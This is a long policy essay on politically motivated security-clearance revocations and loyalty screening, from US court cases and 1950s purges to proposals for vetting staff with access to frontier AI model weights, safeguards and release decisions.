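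The reporters had advantages that Zaid and Kendall lack. Two earlier D.C. Circuit rulings, which Kelly had to follow, give journalists a right to notice and a chance to reply before they lose a hard pass. The pass also doesn't entitle anyone to read secrets, so Kelly could restore it without overruling anyone's prediction about who might leak them. Nearly all the evidence was public. Kelly could also ask for evidence of a security reason and see that it was missing, whereas in a clearance case the government can argue that the judge may not even ask for it.

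Kelly's order covered the White House grounds, and the administration appealed it the next day. It kept excluding the outlets from the Oval Office and Air Force One, where it says the president can choose his guests. On 2 December the outlets asked Kelly to end those exclusions too. He observed that both places hold far fewer journalists, according to International Business Times UK's *'Severe Retaliation'*. The outlets may therefore find it harder to win access there.

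### Intelligence officers removed over diversity work

Judges can also review whether an agency followed its own rules, without examining its motive. In the Mowery case, the Fourth Circuit mentioned that agencies may have to do so, but Mowery had not identified a rule that the CIA broke. On 2 July 2026, the same court ruled for a group of intelligence officers who had identified one.

The officers worked for the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had temporarily assigned them to diversity, equity and inclusion projects. In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end all such positions as far as the law allowed. Within days the agencies put the officers on leave, and in February told them to come in and surrender their badges. The officers sued before the deadline. District Judge Anthony Trenga then stopped the agencies from dismissing them while the case continued.

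The administration had a respectable argument, since presidents may decide which programmes to run and the law gives the heads of both agencies broad power to dismiss staff. Judge Nicole Berner accepted that the officers had no right to keep their jobs. But the agencies' regulations gave staff a chance at reassignment and an appeal when the agency cut jobs, even if the order came from the top. The agencies said they had not been following those regulations anyway. Berner replied that they could not "ignore their own procedures and then use such noncompliance as an excuse", according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*.

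The panel was divided, and the government has asked the full Fourth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*. The argument that an agency must follow its own regulations also won the cases of Dr Peters and John Service in the 1950s. Judges like it because they can check whether an agency followed its regulations without reviewing its security judgment. But winning only gives an employee another chance to persuade the agency, which can still dismiss them after following the correct procedure. An agency can also change the regulations before the next round of dismissals.

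### The case for keeping judges out

Suppose a foreign source tells the CIA that one of its analysts has secretly met a Russian intelligence officer. The report is probably right, but nobody can prove it. The CIA revokes the analyst's clearance, and the analyst, who has criticised the president online, sues for retaliation. The agency might have to reveal the source to defend itself, and if it refuses, a judge might send a possible spy back to work. If judges heard every such claim, anyone who had made political comments could demand the agency's internal messages. In his dissent in Doe's case, Justice Antonin Scalia complained that the United States would have the "world's only secret intelligence agency that must litigate the dismissal of its agents", according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

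Another argument for judicial deference is accountability, since voters can remove a president who lets a spy in but not a judge who does. Courts still defer when the government makes a security case. A divided D.C. Circuit panel did so in September 2026 when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of models from the AI company Anthropic, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

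I find no good answer to this in the analyst's case, and judges probably should stay out of it.

 

That argument is much weaker when a president announces his reason. Judges don't need expertise in espionage to understand a statement that a lawyer is losing access because of his clients. The Justice Department nevertheless told the D.C. Circuit that judges could not intervene even if a president revoked a clearance because its holder refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. A judge can see as well as a security officer can that refusing to pay a bribe is no sign that someone can't keep secrets.

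A judge can also keep the remedy modest, much as Ali did, by canceling the announced decision and letting the agency start an ordinary case if it has grounds for one. If the government shows some evidence of a real leak, the judge could leave the person's access suspended in the meantime.

But a rule that depends on announced motives gives presidents a reason to keep quiet. If Trump had said nothing in September and the letters about security had come first, Kelly would have had a harder case. A future president could have an aide write "security concerns" on a form and never mention the target in public. Someone would then have to look at the agency's files to find the motive.

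### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general can review vetting decisions. They work inside agencies, can usually read classified files, and report to both Congress and the agency head. In the hypothetical case of Ruth Calder, an inspector compared her file with those of the other analysts, which a judge applying the Egan decision would probably have refused to do.

A 2014 law bars agencies from revoking a clearance because the holder reported wrongdoing through approved channels, such as an inspector general. An employee who suspects retaliation can appeal within the agency. If the report contributed to the decision, the agency must show that it would have revoked the clearance anyway, but reviewers must give "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat. An employee who loses can ask the intelligence community's inspector general to convene a panel of three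 inspectors general. The panel can recommend restoring the clearance, but the agency head makes the final decision, and the law gives the employee no right to sue over the merits.

This law protects people from retaliation for reporting misconduct, but not for their politics. It would not help Calder even if someone proved she lost her clearance for campaigning, nor would it help the signers of the laptop letter. Even a whistleblower may not benefit if an agency doesn't follow the law, as happened at the Justice Department while Marcus Allen was suspended.

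The president can also remove inspectors general, which gives them a reason to avoid investigating his decisions about his critics. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken a law requiring 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons, but she did not reinstate them. The administration says the Constitution lets a president remove such officials. Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, though he rehired some.

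### What Congress can do

Members of Congress can question officials and publish what they learn, but they have mostly done so when the other party held the White House. Tricia Newbold told a committee led by Democrats about the overruled clearance denials in Trump's first administration, and Allen testified about the FBI under Biden to a subcommittee led by Republicans. Both inquiries brought out useful facts, but the president's party had little interest in them. When one party controls the White House and both houses of Congress, there may be no inquiry.

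Under Blackmun's exception, Congress could also pass a law telling the Merit Systems Protection Board or the courts to review clearance decisions, perhaps only for claims of political retaliation. Around 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee backed a proposal that would have made the government's published procedures the only lawful way to revoke an employee's clearance and given employees an appeal beyond their own agency. The proposal did not become law.

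Such a law would have stopped an agency from revoking a civil servant's clearance through a post on X. Whether it would have bound the president is less clear. Blackmun also wrote that the president's power over secrets comes from the Constitution, and a president who wanted to ignore the law would cite that passage. The Supreme Court has never decided how far Congress can limit that power.

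## What loyalty screening selects for

Courts, inspectors and Congress mostly hear from people an agency has refused or removed. But screening also shapes the workforce that remains, and this matters most when officials screen for allegiance to a leader or party. They then tend to hire loyalists, but an agency with secrets needs trustworthy people, who follow the rules and report breaches regardless of who gains or loses.

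Some people are both loyal and trustworthy, so a loyalty test won't always select untrustworthy staff. But it favours a trait that may have little to do with keeping secrets, encourages people to hide their views, and drives out those who won't.

### Picking on the wrong trait

In this illustration, which uses invented figures, an agency hires the 10% of applicants who score highest on some measure. It can't observe trustworthiness directly, so it might score applicants on their conduct records (how they handled money, rules and confidential papers in earlier jobs) or on their political loyalty.

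If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% will average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and about two-thirds of applicants score within one standard deviation of the mean.) Multiplying 1.755 by the correlation between the measure and trustworthiness shows how much more trustworthy the new staff are than the average applicant. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means perfect opposites. If conduct records have a correlation of 0.5, staff chosen on them will be 0.5 × 1.755, or 0.88, standard deviations more trustworthy than the average applicant.

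| What the agency scores | Correlation with trustworthiness | Gain in average trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct record | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Conduct and loyalty equally, if loyalty is unrelated | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Political loyalty, if unrelated | 0 | 0 |
| Political loyalty, if negatively related | −0.2 | −0.35 |

Adding loyalty to the screening criteria does harm even when loyalty is irrelevant, because some applicants with mediocre records now beat applicants with better ones. The correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ √2, or about 0.35. Making loyalty an entry requirement is worse. If the agency considers only the most loyal fifth of applicants and hires the half of them with the best conduct records, it still hires 10% of all applicants but gains only 0.40.

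The results depend mainly on the correlations, which nobody has measured. The calculation also assumes that conduct and loyalty are unrelated, that average trustworthiness rises in a straight line with the score, and that nobody fakes a score. Hiring a larger or smaller share of applicants would change the size of the gains but not the order of the rows.

If the correlation for loyalty were 0.2, the equal mix would gain 0.87, almost exactly as much as conduct alone. At higher correlations, the mix would do better. A loyalty score could therefore be worth including, but whoever proposes one should have to show that it predicts how people behave.

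A negative correlation is plausible when the test rewards people for saying what the examiner wants to hear. Suppose an examiner asks applicants whether the president lost an election that he claims to have won. Applicants who believe he won pass, and so do those who will lie to get the job. Applicants who think he lost and say so fail.

### What federal employees learned to hide

In 1951 Jahoda and Cook, two psychologists at New York University, studied how loyalty screening affected employees who still had their jobs. *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952) reports their interviews with 15 university teachers and with professional-rank federal employees in Washington. Jahoda and Cook approached 70 federal employees from more than a dozen agencies, and two refused.

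Each interview began with a hypothetical problem. The interviewer asked people to think of a real colleague they knew to be loyal, and to suppose that he had just learned that a friendly neighbour was an alleged Communist and feared he was under suspicion as a result. The colleague also had an outside job offer that he wouldn't ordinarily accept. The interviewer asked whether he should take the job, talk to the security officers, or wait.

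The answers led to longer conversations about what people had changed in their lives. One person found old copies of the *New Masses*, a Communist magazine, while moving house and burned them. Another took an earlier bus to work because the passengers on the usual one talked about politics. A third remembered colleagues arguing a year or two earlier about whether to admit Communist China to the United Nations. If anyone came into the office and argued for it now, he said, "I would not believe my ears."

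Most of these employees thought some security measures were necessary, and some of their precautions were sensible, such as not discussing work outside the office. But an investigator who visited the third man's office would have learned nothing about what its staff thought of China. Employees who know which opinions count against them will stop expressing them, and a spy has the most reason to do so. Screening for opinions therefore becomes less informative the longer it continues.

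Loyalty screening can also push out people who have done nothing wrong. A few employees said they would advise a colleague to leave at the first hint of a charge because of the cost of fighting it. One described a man who had fought a charge and won, but found that some co-workers no longer trusted him and left anyway.

A high-ranking official told the interviewers that his department rejected applicants if there was "the vaguest doubt" that they were conservative, and told them only that someone else had the job. He blamed pressure from Congress for this and thought the official loyalty program was "not so terrible".

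Jahoda and Cook said their sample was not representative. They chose people who were willing to talk for hours, and had no interviews from before 1947 for comparison. Their subjects also tended not to distinguish Truman's program from McCarthy's speeches and private blacklists, so it's hard to tell how much of the fear the program caused. According to a later article, *Morale in the Federal Civil Service*, apparently nobody else had managed to assess the psychological effects since.

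Not everyone gave in. One employee temporarily lost his post because a member of his sports team was a Communist. He told the board he would go on supporting causes he believed in even if Communists supported them too, and the board cleared him. Employees who trusted their superiors to defend them seemed less likely to change their behaviour, which suggests that a manager can limit some of the damage.

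### The State Department's China specialists

During the Second World War, John Paton Davies and John Service reported from China that the Communists under Mao Zedong were stronger than officials in Washington believed. Davies wrote in 1944 that they were "in China to stay". When Mao won the civil war in 1949, critics accused the State Department's China specialists of having wanted the result they predicted.

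Davies went through nine loyalty and security examinations between 1949 and 1954, according to ChinaFile's *The ‘Breaking of an Honorable Career’*. The first eight found no evidence of disloyalty. The ninth instead considered his "judgment, discretion and reliability" and ruled against him. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles dismissed him in November 1954 and confirmed that the decision was related to his work in China. Davies regained his clearance in 1969, at about 60.

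Davies had made mistakes, and later admitted that he had underestimated the Chinese Communists' commitment to their ideology. A secretary of state may reasonably stop relying on an adviser whose judgment he doubts. But the secretary could have done that by posting Davies elsewhere, and Davies was already working in Peru.

Service's case was less clear-cut. *1950s McCarthy Witch Hunt Who Lost China*, published by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, says the department fired him for his reporting. The Loyalty Review Board's formal reason was that in 1945 he had shown government documents to the editor of *Amerasia*, a left-wing magazine. A grand jury had declined to indict him, but giving official papers to an editor is at least a fair subject for a security inquiry.

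The board's staff were poorly equipped to judge the rest of his work. One staff member asked Service whether the "C-C Clique", which he had often mentioned, meant Chinese Communists. The clique was a right-wing faction of the Nationalist party, which the Communists were fighting, as Service recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2014).

Edmund Clubb, who had run the department's China desk, won his case but resigned after the department moved him to a job that the Los Angeles Times' *A Loyal China Hand* calls meaningless. John Carter Vincent also lost his career. A letter in The Foreign Service Journal (2008) points out that the decrypted Soviet telegrams released in the 1990s do not name Davies, Service or Vincent.

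The department's other diplomats could see how colleagues had suffered for accurate but unwelcome forecasts. John W. Ford, then the department's head of security, remembered senior officials demanding "positive loyalty" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2024). The fear of reporting bad news lasted for years, according to an article in the same journal (2020).

Several writers connect these removals to the Vietnam War. In *Our Government Lacked Experts...on Vietnam*, an extract from his memoir, McNamara (1995) recalls that as defence secretary he had no senior specialist on the region to consult, whereas President Kennedy could turn to diplomats who knew the Soviets intimately during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. McNamara thought people like Davies might have corrected two errors, believing that China was trying to dominate the region and underestimating the nationalism of Ho Chi Minh, North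 Vietnam's leader. The journalist David Halberstam and the historian Barbara Tuchman also thought losing these specialists contributed to the American failure.

Losing the China experts probably did some harm, but the effect on Vietnam policy is easy to overstate, since Vietnam was not their specialty. McNamara also had an interest in blaming his mistakes on a lack of advice. Ignorance can't explain all of them, because he later admitted that he had known the war was going badly and had not said so, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2021). President Johnson heard George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argue against escalation in 1964 and 1965, and escalated anyway. He feared that opponents would accuse him of losing Vietnam as they had accused Truman of losing China, and keeping Davies in his job would not have removed that fear.

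### Why a leader might prefer the less able adviser

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked why rulers so often surround themselves with mediocre people. In their model, a dictator hires an adviser whom an enemy may try to recruit for a plot. A competent adviser is better at telling whether the plot will succeed, which makes him more dangerous.

Suppose half of all plots would succeed. Joining a successful plot is worth 10 to the vizier, joining a failed one is worth −20, and staying loyal is worth 0. An incompetent vizier can't tell which plots will succeed, so joining one is worth (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 20), or −5, on average, and he stays loyal. A competent vizier joins only the plots that will succeed and gains 10 each time. The dictator would fall to half the plots with a competent vizier and to none with an incompetent one, so he may accept bad advice in order to survive.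 This makes more sense for him the weaker his position is.

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls this the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives another reason for the trade-off. A less able subordinate has worse prospects under anyone else, so he works harder to keep his patron in power.

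*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by a co-creator of the vizier model, calls it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea but often impractical for precise forecasts. The model fits an elected president only loosely, since he doesn't expect his chief of staff to stage a coup. He may still worry that an adviser will resign or give damaging testimony, and an adviser with good offers elsewhere is freer to do either.

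Studies of real appointments have found similar results. Guo Xu (2018) examined governors of British colonies over more than a century. When the colonial secretary could appoint whom he liked, governors socially connected to him got colonies with higher salaries, then raised less revenue and invested less. These differences disappeared after Britain ended patronage appointments.

David Lewis (2007) compared US federal programs using management grades that George W. Bush's administration gave them. Programs under political appointees got lower grades than programs under career officials, even though the appointees tended to be better educated and to have more varied experience. The career officials had spent longer in their agencies, which seemed to explain part of the gap.

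These studies measured management, not trustworthiness, and a connection or a political appointment is only a rough sign of loyalty. The studies give a reason to expect loyalists to do some jobs worse, but they don't estimate how many loyalists would leak secrets or cover up a breach.

### When a leader may ask for agreement

Elected leaders have a good argument for choosing people who agree with them. Voters elect a president to carry out a program, and he can't do it alone. If unelected career staff delay or bury policies they dislike, they overrule the voters.

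Officials do sometimes undermine a president's decisions. James Jeffrey, a retired career diplomat who returned as Trump's envoy for Syria, said in 2020 that his team had been "playing shell games" to hide how many American troops were there. Trump had ordered most of them home. Jeffrey may have been right about Syria, but the decision was Trump's.

Disagreement can also be costly without any deception. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched American personnel files with voter registrations and followed the same procurement officers through changes of president. Cost overruns on the contracts an officer oversaw were about 8% higher when the officer's party was out of power. The most likely explanation was low morale.

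Purging the staff does not reliably solve the problem, because the next president inherits whoever survived. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen*, calls the Far Eastern bureau "the hardest nut to crack" for Kennedy's new team and says it had lost its best China experts to McCarthyism. Averell Harriman, who took over the bureau in late 1961, described it as "a disaster area filled with human wreckage", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2008). So the removals of the early 1950s left an elected president with a more rigid bureaucracy.

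How much agreement a leader can fairly demand depends on the job. In *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled for two Republican public defenders whose new Democratic boss wanted to dismiss them. It held that an employer who requires party allegiance has to show that the work can't be done effectively without it. The Court thought a governor could meet this standard for assistants who write his speeches or explain his views to the press, but a public defender's duty is to the client, whatever party runs the office.

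The argument for choosing people who agree with the president is therefore strong for a speechwriter, a White House adviser or a cabinet secretary who sets priorities, especially if they leave office when he does. It is weak for an inspector general, a security adjudicator or an intelligence analyst, whose findings should be the same whoever benefits. Sharing a president's hopes for a war does not make an analyst more useful to him when he is deciding whether to start it.

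Ambassadors and bureau heads are harder to categorize, because they carry out policy but also report facts that may count against it. A president can ask whether they will follow lawful instructions they dislike, and check whether they did so under presidents of both parties. This tests their conduct, so Jeffrey's answer about the troops would count against him however he voted.

Even a speechwriter chosen for loyalty should go through ordinary vetting before reading secrets. A president can judge better than any security officer whether an aide shares his views, but, as in Natalie Harp's case, his trust does not replace a background check.

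## Vetting people who control powerful AI: which posts, and who would do the screening

The most sensitive jobs at a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, are more like an intelligence analyst's job than a speechwriter's. The people who do them should follow the same rules no matter who benefits. Five kinds of access could allow the most harm.

| What the person can do | Possible harm | What might catch it |
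|---|---|---|
| Copy model weights, the file of learned numbers that constitutes a trained model | A foreign government or criminal group gets the whole model, and nobody can take it back | Transfer logs, or a rule that two people must approve a copy |
| Switch off safeguards | The model helps someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon | Monitoring of users' requests and the model's answers |
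| Set training objectives | The model favours a company, party or leader in ways that users don't notice | Colleagues who review changes, or outside tests, perhaps much later |
| Run dangerous-capability tests | The tester hides an alarming result or keeps a dangerous technique | A separate team that repeats the tests |
| Approve release | A dangerous model reaches the public | Someone else with the power to refuse |

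Job titles don't reliably show who has this access. An engineer who maintains the servers may be able to copy the weights even if a famous researcher at the same company cannot.

Ordinary security vetting suits the people who can copy a model's weights, because stealing them resembles stealing other secrets, and debts or foreign contacts may be relevant. It is less suited to the people who approve releases. The greater risk with them is that they cut corners because a competitor is about to launch, and a background check would not show that.

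### The case for vetting lab staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for strict vetting in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a rival could match years of American work by stealing either the weights or the "algorithmic secrets", meaning the research breakthroughs behind the next model. An employee can carry such a secret in their head. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, though only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

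He wanted those people to undergo "extreme personnel vetting", constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. He also wanted labs to require several people's approval before anyone could run code. In his view only the government could do all this, because it can investigate employees intensively and imprison those who leak. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights from even the best-protected private lab if that were its top priority.

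Most of the state espionage that Aschenbrenner listed was hacking, which vetting employees would not stop. He also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within two years, which outsiders can't easily check because a successful theft may stay hidden. His point about the dozens who need to know is still useful for designing a vetting system, because it suggests that the strictest checks could cover very few people.

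In a 2024 report for the State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that someone could steal advanced models and use them as weapons. It called for legally required safeguards at the labs.

Some proposals go further and would bring the leading labs' work into a single government project. This would simplify vetting, because everyone could hold an ordinary clearance. But a researcher who failed the vetting would have nowhere else to do the same work, much as William Greene could no longer work in aeronautics after losing his clearance.

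The SL5 Task Force has a more gradual plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its members include AI lab decision-makers, security researchers and national security leaders. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines Security Level 5 as protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers. The task force wants labs to vet anyone with unescorted access to model weights in proportion to that access, and to rescreen them when they move to a more sensitive role. It is developing two ways to do this. The government could investigate people and decide whether to clear them, or labs could run their own five-tier version of the clearance system. The task force has not decided whether private vetting can be good enough at the top tier.

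### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a conference room television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations, and he pleaded not guilty in November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

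His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government (Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights or source code.

If the allegations are true, vetting might have helped. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that, according to a court filing, Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. He had also said on a podcast that he belonged to a group advising Saudi organisations. Neither is wrongdoing, but an investigator could have asked about both. An investigator would have learned much less from his nationality alone, because people who had done nothing suspicious had the same nationality.

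The arrest renewed an argument about hiring foreign staff. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post, reports that Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire said the industry should focus on hiring American citizens. In April Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and said that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. Foreign governments do pressure their citizens abroad, but if the labs excluded those citizens, they would lose many of their best researchers.

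### The government's offer of help, and its power to end contracts

In April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked how the companies vetted staff with privileged access and how many Chinese nationals could reach model weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

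On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI and national security. It directs the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. The help these officials may offer includes "assisting with personnel vetting". The deadline was 3 October, 120 days after the signing.

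Those four words are all the memorandum says about vetting lab staff. It doesn't specify which employees the agencies would check, what criteria they would use, or whether someone who failed could appeal.

Another section tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent with policies laid out in section 2". Those policies include:

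- making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff without delay
- ensuring that no company can disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's approval
- not developing or using AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias" or carry out unlawful surveillance

An agency head can make exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants.

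The administration has a good reason to want control over systems already in use. Soldiers could die if a supplier switched one off during an operation, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the rule as protection for them. Vinh Nguyen, the data scientist on Tulsi Gabbard's list, also saw sense in the approach. He wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the government was trying to manage its dependence on technology it could not build itself, but he thought Congress, not the president alone, should set the limits on how the government uses the technology.

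The rule on ideological bias is harder to apply fairly because the memorandum does not define the term. An official who disliked a model's answers could call them biased, and the people who set the model's training objectives would then put their employer's contracts at risk.

The heads of the Pentagon and national intelligence are responsible both for offering vetting help and for ending contracts. A lab may therefore find it hard to refuse their help or to keep an employee they advise against. Mondaq similarly asks whether joining the memorandum's planned reserve of outside AI experts might informally become a condition of doing business with the government.

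### The June letter to Anthropic

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department screened a lab's employees by nationality. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered people inside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer.

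The department used export-control law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. An American company had also reportedly warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards.

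Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that it had seen only one technique, which exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by law.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, some "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the restrictions on both models after reassessing the risk. He specifically included deemed exports in his announcement, which is quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

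Mayer Brown, a law firm, says the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department public facts to support its view of the risk from foreign intelligence services. But the firm calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The department had also told companies in three earlier opinions that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

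The order was a crude way to screen employees. It treated Canadian engineers like Chinese ones, and people who tested safeguards like people who wrote marketing copy. It does badly on the first two parts of the test for political abuse, because nobody had shown that every foreign nationality was linked to spying for China or Russia, and foreign staff lost access before anyone reviewed them.

The third part is less clear. Anthropic said a rival's public model could do the same things, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, so it is fair to ask whether the administration singled the company out. But OpenAI also limited the release of a new model that month at the government's request. The department's security concern may have been sincere, even though the remedy was far too broad.

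In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy. They warned in their letter (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026) that sudden restrictions from a "black-box" process might drive customers to Chinese models.

### Screening by access instead of nationality

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that labs copy what defence contractors and chipmakers have done for decades. Those companies write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. At an AI lab, the amount of screening would depend on what a person can reach:

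- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would answer questions about travel, foreign contacts and business ties.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, under criteria adapted from the government's clearance guidelines.

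Under the plan, AI labs would log employees' prompts and the model's answers. Other companies log who opens a sensitive file, but a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file.

This is a much better system than a ban, because it screens people by their contacts and conduct. Nationality would still matter, since some work would require an export licence, with a separate application for each foreign employee, and arms-export rules generally deny licences for Chinese nationals. According to the article, labs would probably keep those employees out of a few weapons-related tests but let them use models for other work. The article is about the leakage of technology, so it does not cover how to screen the people who set training objectives or approve releases.

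California law complicates deeper checks. Under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background must describe the inquiry to that person in writing, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

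Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the California law for a defined set of AI jobs. Either change would solve Lyons's problem but remove the employee's best chance of correcting a mistake. A lab engineer could then be unable to answer her accusers, as Dorothy Bailey was. A narrower exception would let the government hide a source but require it to tell the employee the concern.

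### Who would do the screening

A lab, a government agency or an independent body could do the screening.

| Screener | Information | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Knows the jobs and can read access logs, but has no right to see classified intelligence | Wants to protect its secrets, but also to move fast and avoid embarrassment | Employment and privacy law, and its own board |
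| Government agency | Has intelligence files, but knows less about the lab's work | Wants to stop spies, but may also want to please the president | Congress, inspectors general, and courts that often defer |
| Independent body | Depends on what labs and agencies share | Depends on who appoints its members and pays for it | Depends on the law that creates it |

Suppose an engineer who can copy model weights has a brother who works at a Chinese state laboratory. She has also criticised the president online and complained to her managers that they rushed a safety test.

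The lab can see that she has never opened a file she didn't need, and can move her to other work while it asks questions. But it may not know whether her brother's employer works with Chinese intelligence. Her complaint also gives the lab a motive to call her a security risk, and it may be too lenient with an employee who never complains. Google and OpenAI were already screening staff more closely in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. But five people told reporters, in an account published by NDTV, that some OpenAI employees who warned about loose access concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program is working.

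An agency may know a lot about the brother's laboratory, and its officials may also read her posts about the president. If they tell the AI lab only that they don't recommend her, she can't find out which of these counted against her. The agency could then say the lab made the decision, while the lab could say it followed expert advice. MI5 and the BBC divided responsibility this way for decades.

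She would probably have fewer rights than a defence contractor's engineer, because Eisenhower's 1960 order covers access to classified information, and a private company's model weights are not usually classified. Unless a new law or contract gave her a hearing, she might have to rely on employment law.

An independent body could examine the lab's logs and the agency's intelligence together, then compare her case with those of colleagues who also have relatives in China. Neither of the SL5 Task Force's two routes includes such a body, so someone would have to design one. Separation from the employer would not be enough to protect her, since the Loyalty Review Board was also outside the employing departments and still reopened cases that employees had already won.

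Labs are best placed to control everyday access, and government agencies are best placed to warn them about foreign intelligence services. An independent body would probably be most useful deciding disputed cases, because it would then need files on only a few people instead of the whole workforce.

It could also cover the chief executive, who may have the final say on training objectives and releases. A lab's security staff can't credibly investigate someone who could dismiss them. The government already clears senior managers at companies that do classified work. But if it could declare the head of an AI lab unfit for any work on powerful models, a president could use that power to remove executives who opposed him.

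## How vetting for AI control could select loyalists, and the objections

If a president could veto lab executives, or an executive could label critics security risks, the posts that control powerful AI might fill up with loyalists. No country has tried such a system yet, so the case for expecting this result is an argument with four steps:

1. The criteria for these posts are vague, so whoever applies them can favour allies.
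2. The work is secret, so outsiders can't see this happening.
3. The posts are few, so a leader can choose every holder personally.
4. AI can replace many of the people whose refusal once limited a leader, so controlling those few posts may be enough.

### Which steps rest on history

History supports the first two steps, vague criteria and secrecy, well. Truman's loyalty boards punished "sympathetic association" without defining it, and candidates for BBC jobs never learned that MI5 had advised against them. NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on AI, similarly lets agencies end contracts over an "ideological bias" that it does not define. But vague criteria and secrecy only make abuse possible, and someone with authority also has to want loyalists. Today's clearance guidelines also end in a "common sense judgment", yet there is no sign that politics decides most cases.

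The third step has partial support. No president could check the allegiance of 3.7 million clearance holders, but Leopold Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people needed the details of any one AI breakthrough. The State Department's China specialists were a similarly small group, and their critics knew them by name. Most of the best-known specialists lost their careers. Abuse is also harder to prove in a small group, because an inspector may have no similar case to compare it with.

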